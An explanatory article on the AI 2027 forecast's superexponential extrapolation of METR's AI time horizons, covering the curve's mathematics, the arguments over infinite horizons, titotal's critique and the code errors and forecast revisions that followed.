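# Superexponential extrapolation of AI time horizons and the AI 2027 dispute

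## What does it mean for each doubling to take less time than the last?

Superexponential extrapolation of AI progress assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A superexponential curve therefore bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. On some such curves, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a few years. The quantity that doubles here is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

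In April 2025, the forecasters behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, put 40 to 45% weight on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. In June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the curve and the model around it. The forecasters conceded several errors but kept the curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

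The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A harder one, rewriting a trading simulator to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip, takes eight hours, and the longest takes thirty hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human runs, so the researchers estimated the time.

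AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every run a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is how long the task takes humans, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. σ reaches 0.8 when its argument is ln 4, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β). In METR's data, this factor was between four and six. The AI 2027 forecast used the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025.

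A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The two hours are also closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what somebody who knows the project would need. On real problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

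The horizons of leading models fell close to a straight line when plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of 19 March, put the doubling time at around seven months over the previous six years. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the exact figures as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon. METR's revised paper gives 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) for the 50% horizon and 204 for the 80% horizon. Over those six years, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

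Kwa and colleagues also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the same data points. Both fitted poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variance. They declined to try curves with more parameters, because a dozen AI models are too few to fit them reliably. They noticed that the newest models were above the trend but could not tell whether this was noise.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

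The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 only weeks after METR published its trend. The scenario runs month by month to the end of 2027, and in it a leading company has a superhuman coder by early that year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big questions, including timing. He allowed that one could argue over whether this meant the median or the mode.

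The case for the date is in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, for which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when the first superhuman coder would exist. Roughly, this is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer.

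AI 2027 uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The first, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon and extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It then adds a median of four months for making such a system cheap and fast, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. Most inputs are probability distributions, and the program samples from them repeatedly to produce a spread of dates.

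Jurkovic set the required horizon at 1.5 months and Lifland at ten years, both in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year. Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough, but he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were not the best engineers. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. This was a compromise between METR's headline trend of seven months, the 3.5 months they estimated from METR's data from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on a separate benchmark of software bug fixes. Their starting pace was therefore well above METR's headline trend, even before they considered whether each doubling would take less time than the last.

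The second method, benchmarks and gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match the best humans on it, and how many more months of progress would then produce a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for work without ready-made feedback, about 3 for handling several projects at once and learning the company's own, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for gaps he had not foreseen. Lifland trusted this method more, but its largest gap, the 18 months, is itself an extrapolation of time horizons, so both methods depend on the disputed curve.

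Superexponential growth is one of three possible shapes for the trend. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential and 10% to subexponential, where each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) puts the first two at roughly 40% each, which matches Jurkovic's superexponential share but is a little below the other three figures. A later revision doesn't explain the difference, because *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the supplement without its later edits, has the same percentages. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the superexponential share: the apparent speed-up since 2024 and a hunch that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

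### The curve and its end date

Lifland and Jurkovic stated the rule in a sentence, without an equation. titotal worked the equation out, and it takes only school algebra.

Call the first doubling time T and let d be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The first doubling takes T, the second Td, the third Td², and so on. With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9 that makes 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

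t = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the sum never passes T/(1 − d), however many doublings go into it. For AI 2027's values that limit is 45 months. To get the horizon at a given time, turn the equation round: 0.9ⁿ = 1 − t/45, hence n = ln(1 − t/45)/ln 0.9. The horizon H is the starting horizon H₀ multiplied by 2ⁿ, which simplifies to

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

with t in months and the exponent equal to ln 2/ln 0.9. At t = 45 the bracket is zero and H is infinite. Past that point the formula gives nonsense: titotal put in a date in 2030 and got a complex number.

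This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike many other superexponential curves. Its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining before that date. Here the rate is 6.58/(45 − t) per month, or about 15% a month at the start, 31% after two years and 73% after three. The textbook hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/2T), is the case d = 0.5, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last. With d = 0.9, growth accelerates much more gradually, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential for a long time.

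The table starts both curves at 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaves out any speed-up of research by AI.

| Months from start | Each doubling 10% shorter (d = 0.9) | Exponential (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 42 | 14 million hours | 161 hours |

After one year, the gap between the exponential and superexponential curves falls within the error bars METR puts on any single model. After two years, the gap is nearly a factor of four. After three, the superexponential curve reaches about five working years, while the exponential curve reaches a week and a half of full-time work.

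The end date depends heavily on d, which the authors had little evidence for. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon reaches infinity after 30 months (September 2027) if d is 0.85, after 45 months (December 2028) if it is 0.9, and after 56 months (late 2029) if it is 0.92. The original model used 0.9 in every superexponential run, with no allowance for uncertainty. The first doubling time matters just as much. If d stays at 0.9 but the first doubling takes METR's seven months, the end date moves out to 70 months, in early 2031.

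The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T/(1 − d), which titotal raised as an objection. Two people who accept the superexponential curve can also disagree enormously about the time horizon a superhuman coder requires and still agree fairly closely on when it arrives, provided both horizons are long enough. Lifland's ten years is about eighty times Jurkovic's month and a half. Getting from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's takes some 28 months on the exponential curve (from month 45 to month 73), but under eight on the superexponential one (from month 29 to month 37).

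### Effective compute and calendar time

So far, t has meant calendar months. In the model it means something slightly different, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion.

The simulation first calculates how much progress it would take to reach a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Each month stands for a fixed percentage increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The 10% rule applies on this scale, so it is a claim that each doubling of the time horizon takes a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last.

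The simulation then converts progress into dates, accounting for a second kind of acceleration. AI systems help with AI research, so effective compute grows faster and a calendar month comes to include more than a month of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic represented this with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster algorithmic research goes because of AI help. In the median run, it starts at about 1.1 and grows exponentially to 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. (The code for this growth had a bug, which they later acknowledged.) They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in raw compute, which the multiplier doesn't affect. With Lifland's numbers, overall progress when the superhuman coder arrives is therefore (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times the 2024 pace.

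The model applied this conversion to every run, including the "exponential" ones. In an exponential run where each doubling requires 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate, a doubling takes only about four weeks by the time the superhuman coder arrives. titotal is therefore right that the "exponential" case is superexponential in calendar time. In December 2025 the authors added a note to the supplement saying that the 45/45/10 question concerns the trend before any automation of research. In the superexponential runs, faster research compounds with the built-in shortening of each doubling, so the time horizon reaches infinity in less than the 45 months given by the formula.

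So someone can reject the 10% rule and still expect horizons to grow superexponentially because AI helps with research. A chart of horizons against release dates therefore cannot settle the matter alone. An upward bend might come from either source, and a straight line might hide a superexponential relation to effective compute if compute grew more slowly in the same years. The forecasters have come to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the horizon is as a function of effective compute, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

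### The original results and the authors' later forecasts

These are the median dates for a superhuman coder in the April 2025 supplement, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last row gives the forecasters' judgment after considering factors outside the models.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
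| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's own median was later than either of his models' medians because he put some weight on the possibility that the model was flawed or left things out, as he recalls in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The year in the scenario's title was closer to a mode, the single most likely year. With distributions this lopsided, the mode can fall well before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In Lifland's version of the time-horizon model, the mode was 2026.

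A revision in May 2025 moved the medians of his two models to February 2029 and March 2030. The authors also pushed back their personal forecasts for artificial general intelligence, a later milestone than the superhuman coder. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

The forecasts then reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which replaces a company's researchers as well as its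 coders, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI.

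## Why might time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Lifland bases the case for a superexponential curve mainly on two arguments about what a time horizon is, and only slightly on METR's data. The original supplement gave each argument a few sentences, and titotal complained that this was almost no justification for such an important choice. Lifland explained both at length in late 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Both concern the trend before any speed-up of research by AI.

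### Infinite time horizons

Suppose somebody builds an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. Its success rate never drops below 80%, however long the task, so its 80% time horizon is infinite. If time horizons grew exponentially with effective compute, each doubling would take the same percentage increase in compute, and reaching an infinite horizon would take an infinite amount. So if a finite amount is enough to build this AI, the percentage increase needed for each doubling must shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Kwa and colleagues at METR made the same argument, writing that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, with an asymptote (a vertical line that the curve approaches but never crosses) at the date of its deployment.

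titotal thinks infinite horizons make no sense. A thousand-year horizon already means a task that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, and an infinite one, taken literally, means a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

Lifland replies that people are using two definitions. On the human-relative definition, a task's length is the time it takes the people who succeed at it. On the intrinsic definition, length is a measure of difficulty, something like the number of steps or subtasks. An infinite intrinsic horizon does look impossible, because there is always a harder task. But an infinite human-relative horizon only requires an AI to be reliable enough at every task people can do, so it never has to attempt an infinitely long one. Lifland uses the human-relative definition because METR measures how long tasks take people, and because he has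 not found a precise version of the intrinsic one.

The predicted acceleration therefore depends partly on the measure used. AI Futures Project doesn't expect it on every measure of AI ability. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the counterpart of exponential growth in time horizons. An AI could improve steadily on that index while its time horizon rose sharply as it passed human ability.

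Lifland also adds a condition that METR doesn't impose. To count as succeeding, the AI must be as fast as the median person at the AI company who does similar work, and its share of the company's computing budget for automation must match the share of human coders the task would occupy. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and more compute. For an AI with better long-horizon skills than people, he sees three possible relationships between success and task length:

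- Success rises with length, because the AI makes better use of the extra time than people do. The 80% horizon is infinite.
- Success falls with length but levels off above 80%. The horizon is again infinite.
- Success keeps falling and drops below 80% at some extreme length. The horizon is enormous but finite.

He considers a finite horizon a real possibility, but substantially less likely than an infinite one. The April 2025 supplement was more doubtful. In a passage that titotal quotes, it said that horizons might never become infinite, because METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate rather than on whether it beats people. It added that the horizon stays finite as long as success declines with task length, as it did for METR's human testers. titotal pointed out that the only argument for a curve that actually reaches infinity was one that its own authors would not endorse. The supplement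 conceded too much, since a declining success rate could still level off above 80%, though it may not.

To get some purchase on that, Lifland imagines human coders who work 100 times faster. If their performance were perfectly repeatable, they would finish everything they could finish before, with time to spare, and their horizon would be infinite. Real coders sometimes take a wrong path. At 100 times the speed, though, they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and they can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success is

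1 − (1 − p)^100

With p at 2%, this comes to 87%, and it stays above 80% as long as p is at least 1.6%. Lifland expects a superintelligence to eventually be more like coders sped up a million times, in which case p would need to be only 1.6 in a million.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but a coder who lacks the one idea a task requires will probably lack it on all hundred attempts. Also, p could be tiny for long tasks, because METR times only the people who succeed. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gave the example of tasks that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeded at them 30% of the time would get a 50% horizon of under an hour, even though it was far better at them than people are. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is only about 1%. Lifland answered that he would rather consider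 one typical person and assume that this person would eventually solve the task, even if only by trying every possible strategy.

Long tasks also have more steps, and language models behave somewhat randomly at each one. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases an objection on this. If an AI has a chance ε of making an unrecoverable error at each step, its success rate over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, the success rate drops below 80% after 22 steps, and with ε at 0.1%, after 223. Doubling the horizon then requires halving the error rate, and an infinite horizon requires an error rate of exactly zero.

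Error correction can greatly extend the horizon. If each extra check independently caught half of the remaining errors, ten more checks per step would hold the overall failure rate steady on a task about a thousand times longer. But a fixed amount of compute per step limits the number of checks, so the horizon would be enormous but finite. How soon this matters depends on why AIs fail at long tasks now. METR's longer tasks are harder and also have more steps, so its trend reflects both the ability to find difficult solutions and the ability to avoid slips. According to the LessWrong post, horizons will probably keep growing exponentially if slips are the bottleneck, and will probably grow superexponentially for a while if intelligence is.

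A physicist commenting on AI Futures Project's blog doubted that superhuman AI needs an infinite time horizon. The commenter estimated that an engineer does about ten years of actual software engineering in a career, so an AI that was reliable at ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Its horizon could go on growing exponentially to 100 years and then 1,000. From AI 2027's starting values, an exponential curve gets from 15 minutes to a thousand working years in 23 doublings, or under nine years.

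The forecasters answered with a toy model that plots a person's performance against time spent as one straight line and the AI's as another. The AI's line starts higher because it has more knowledge, but climbs more slowly, and the time horizon is where the two lines cross. The model yields an asymptote only if the AI's slope catches up with the human one, after which the lines never cross. With a constant head start, the crossing time is inversely proportional to the gap between the slopes. If progress closes the gap by a fixed amount at a time, the horizon reaches infinity along the d = 0.5 hyperbola, which accelerates much faster than AI 2027's curve. If progress instead closes it by a fixed percentage at a time, the gap never disappears and the horizon keeps growing exponentially.

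*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, another LessWrong post, points out that if exponential growth cannot produce superintelligence, that may only mean that AI is not currently on course to produce it. The argument for superexponential growth therefore needs an independent reason to expect superintelligence at a finite level of effective compute. Lifland's reason is that people are probably nowhere near the limit of coding ability, but this gives little indication of how much compute AI would need to surpass them.

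### Skills that carry over between long tasks

Lifland has another argument for why successive doublings might get easier, which he calls less precise than the argument from infinity. A project that takes months or years has a recursive structure. It involves splitting the work into subtasks and attempting them in turn, then trying again or changing the plan when one fails. Planning, breaking down problems and noticing mistakes therefore help at many points in a long task, and in other long tasks too. Very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less.

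Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks means learning many unrelated things, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly means getting somewhat better at planning and error correction. Lifland expects progress to be more sudden when the skills are closely related. He admitted to AXRP that he has had trouble writing this intuition down in a formally sound way.

AI 2027 did attach a number to it. A note to one of its graphs suggested that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each gap contains roughly six doublings, so under the 10% rule the later gap costs 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 times as much as the earlier one. titotal agreed that the arithmetic works. By the same rule, the doubling from one month to two costs about 60% as much as the doubling from one day to two. (titotal's text has this as "60% easier", which is a slip.)

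Titotal disputes the claim for people, and even more for language models. An amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes years of experience. Language models learn from vast numbers of examples, and far fewer exist for long tasks than for short ones. Nobody had measured the supposed halving of difficulty, and titotal wanted a metric that would show it.

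If Lifland is right about how planning skills generalise, an AI might not need many examples of year-long projects, since it could learn to plan and correct itself on shorter ones. But it is uncertain whether these skills generalise that way, and the supplement itself said that the human pattern might not transfer to AIs. They had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, and each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

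*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* draws a comparison with hiring. Employers use week-long work trials to fill jobs that last for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AIs can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs, so ability at short tasks evidently predicts ability at long ones much less well for AIs than for people. METR's day-long tasks are more like work trials than like a day of real work.

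The same post still considers superexponential growth plausible. An AI that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it, by completing a series of weeks-long pieces. By then, however, its horizon on METR's tidier tasks might be several months, so any acceleration would start at a longer METR horizon than "weeks" suggests. The post also says that research inside AI companies may suit this approach unusually well, because few projects there last much more than a year.

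If Lifland is right that AIs are improving most at long-horizon skills, their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. METR's data could reveal this, because β, the slope in METR's formula, should shrink from model to model. A smaller β can mean a much longer horizon. For an AI that succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 12.25^(1/β) minutes. That is 23 minutes when β is 0.8, which is in the range METR's data imply, almost nine hours when β is 0.4, and more than two working years when β is 0.2. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that β was perhaps not shrinking yet.

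### The recent speed-up and the release gap

The supplement also cited the faster growth in METR's data since 2024. METR had suggested that the cause was training models to act as agents, but added that this might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. titotal objected that the recent speed-up could equally be temporary or the start of a new, faster exponential. AI Futures Project agrees that the speed-up isn't strong evidence and prefers to rely on the conceptual arguments. Lifland would expect growth to become superexponential eventually whatever the past data looked like, and he told AXRP that citing those data in support therefore felt a bit like cheating.

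The supplement's remaining argument was wrong. It held that the trend tilted further towards superexponential growth because AI companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. By the supplement's account, GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its pre-training ended and Grok 3 after one month. titotal showed that a shrinking delay has the opposite effect. Suppose one model is finished in month 0 and released in month 7, and a better one is finished in month 24 and released in month 25. They were finished 24 months apart but released only 18 months apart. If the horizon doubled four times between them, a chart of release dates shows a doubling every 4.5 months, when the true rate is one every six.

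A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and a delay that has shrunk only recently could explain part of the apparent speed-up. titotal gave this point only limited weight, because GPT-4 probably improved during its seven-month delay and because a steadily shrinking delay would change only the trend's slope, not its curvature. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

### From an asymptote to a forecast

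Even if the argument from infinity is sound, it shows only that the curve becomes vertical at some point. A trend that stayed exponential for another ten years and then shot up would be as consistent with the argument as AI 2027's curve is. AI Futures Project acknowledges that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the asymptote, but guesses that the transition will be more gradual. The skills argument is more helpful here because it suggests where growth should start to outpace an exponential. Lifland puts that point somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, where planning and correcting errors start to dominate in his own experience of coding.

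He also tried to estimate d from intuition. He judged how hard various jumps in task length are relative to one another, without looking at what his answers would imply for the curve. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7, which would make the longer jump only about 13% as hard as the shorter one.

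By Lifland's own estimates, the AI 2027 curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and no single d fits both. This matters because the forecast starts at short horizons. Lifland looked for a better function but didn't find one as simple, so the group's next model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps the old function with a median d of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 because it reproduced past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. The original choice of 0.9 was cruder still, and he told AXRP that it had just seemed roughly reasonable.

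The later model is also very sensitive to d. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising d from 0.92 to 1, with the model's other settings at their defaults, delays the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

The forecasters have become more confident that growth is superexponential. AI Futures Project now considers the original 45% too low, and in 2026 Lifland put the figure at about 90%. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 45% was all on d = 0.9, while the 90% covers every value below 1, including some like 0.99 that Lifland says hardly differ from exponential growth in practice. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, d = 0.99 puts the asymptote more than 37 years away. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons.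 His figure is for a fit to the measurements, which are not the main source of Lifland's confidence.

Filan asked Lifland on AXRP whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately fit the past data with an asymptote in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them would extrapolate the same way.

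## What did titotal find wrong with the model, and what did its authors change?

The simulation that produced AI 2027's dates contained mistakes, so someone could accept every argument for a superexponential curve and still distrust those dates. titotal found the mistakes by going through the roughly 300 lines of code and running the simulation backwards as well as forwards. The forecasters paid $500 for these findings under a bounty they had offered to critics.

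### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed only the simulation's starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. titotal traced this to the formula for the end date, T/(1 − d), which doesn't contain the starting horizon.

Going from 15 minutes down to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. From 15 minutes, Lifland's threshold of ten working years is 16.3 doublings away, and from 15 nanoseconds it is 52.1. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the times are:

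45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ≈ 36.9 months

45 × (1 − 0.9^52.1) ≈ 44.8 months

So the 36 extra doublings add only eight months, whereas on an exponential curve they would add more than thirteen years. The altered run takes 44 months to reach a 15-minute time horizon. By then each doubling takes about three days, and the run goes from 15 minutes to ten years in under four weeks. The original run takes three years to do the same. titotal accepted that a formula can be a fair approximation for a short period even if it eventually breaks down, but he wanted strong evidence for a curve that behaves like this.

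The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AIs already are, so the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon should be 4.5 months wherever the curve begins. If the curve began at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take over 16 years, and the horizon would reach infinity after about 163 years. They also doubted that such a tiny horizon means anything, since METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people.

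This answers the thought experiment well, and it also matters for realistic changes to the starting horizon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 7.5 minutes, shifting the curve delays the ten-year threshold by five months, while changing only the starting horizon delays it by less than one month. titotal had complained that the simulation fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes despite METR's wide error bars. Lifland thought adding this uncertainty would make little difference, and five months is small compared with a forecast interval of many years.

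### The bug in the research speed-up

The most consequential error was in the AI R&D progress multiplier, which in Lifland's median run rises from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrives. If s is the share of the necessary progress already made, the code calculated the multiplier as

m = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

Halfway through, this is the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, or 3.06. Lifland had meant only the part above 1, which is the help that AI actually provides, to grow exponentially:

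m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^s

That comes to 1.87 halfway through a run, so the simulation had AI helping more than twice as much at that point as Lifland intended.

titotal exposed the problem with a backcast, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. When s is negative, the first formula soon drops below 1. A multiplier of 1 means that AI gives researchers no help, so anything lower implies that AI tools were slowing them down. With Jurkovic's settings, titotal got about 0.6 for 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster since then. For the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, a superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be only 1.17.

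titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified. Lifland called it a coding mistake, and acknowledged that the write-up had been too vague to prove what he had intended. His best evidence was that the original code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be an odd thing to do unless he meant to interpolate those smaller numbers. The forecasters then collected six people's estimates of past multipliers, and the corrected formula roughly matched them.

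The bug also distorted the backcast of time horizons. titotal found that the superexponential curve, combined with the research speed-up, didn't match METR's past data at all, while the exponential came closer. The forecasters reproduced this result, but after they fixed the bug, the superexponential curve fitted much better and the exponential fitted the earliest models worse.

A rough calculation without any research speed-up shows why. OpenAI released GPT-3 about 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running the 10% rule back from 15 minutes gives GPT-3 an 80% horizon of about 4 seconds, while an exponential with 4.5-month doublings gives 0.14 seconds. METR's figure is 2 seconds. The bug had made the exponential look better by slowing past research in the model, which compensated for a doubling time much shorter than the historical one.

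The forecasters admit that the improved fit was partly luck. They hadn't tried a backcast before publishing, and say they would have caught the bug if they had. They also give less weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR tested those on a different kind of task, and they find it implausible that GPT-3 had a two-second horizon. But the two curves differ most on the early models, so discounting those models also weakens the backcast as support for the superexponential. On models from 2024 onward, the exponential fitted better after the correction than before it.

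Fixing the bug alone pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. A smaller error remained, because the simulation counted some of AI's help with research twice. It measured progress relative to the pace of 2024, which by the forecasters' estimates already included a 3 to 8% speedup from AI, but its starting multiplier of 1.1 was relative to research without any AI.

### The graph that came from no model run

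AI 2027's website illustrated its forecast with a curve rising through METR's data points. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model hadn't produced this curve, which he had meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the grounds that their horizons were too short to be meaningful.

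The graph mattered because people used it to judge new evidence. When OpenAI released better models in April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more readable, presented their results as matching the curve AI 2027 had predicted. Kokotajlo posted that the results seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction, but warned that it was far too early to tell. Comparing new models with that curve did not test the forecast in the supplement.

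titotal noticed that the curve didn't follow its own caption either. It took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds, and about a year to go from 16 to 30, a drop of a third instead of 15%. Months later the forecasters found the cause. Their code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

They apologised and explained that Lifland had planned to substitute a real model run but ran out of time before publication. They also said the mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, so plotting the right curve would have made the new results look like stronger support for their forecast. That is a fair defence against the suspicion that the error made their forecast look better. Even so, they agreed that the new results were mostly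 evidence of how fast horizons were doubling, and gave little evidence of whether the doubling time was shrinking.

### The unused fit to RE-Bench

For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, which they took to be a score of 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores and assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. titotal let the data determine the ceiling instead, and got a curve on which AI had already nearly reached its maximum. The supplement reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but the forecasters had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5.

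Lifland defended choosing a ceiling by judgment. titotal's fit levelled off at about 0.5, which could not be right because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. This is a good reason to reject titotal's ceiling, but it also shows how little anyone could infer about the date from the scores alone.

The simulation used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, not the logistic fit. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026.

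titotal originally called this a clear falsehood, believing that the write-up had omitted the hand-entered dates. They were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal retracted the charge and apologised, but still held that a reader would think the fitted curve drove the results. Lifland replied that the fit had informed the estimates without determining them. He had expected slower progress than the fit implied, for instance, because the first three months of 2025 had passed without a new top score. He clarified the text, and largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose. It was left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon paper, and the forecasters dropped it from their next model.

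### What the corrections added up to

With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes include corrections prompted by titotal and by another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500, as well as a few smaller improvements the forecasters made on their own. Only nine months of the 27-month shift came directly from an error that titotal identified, the interpolation bug.

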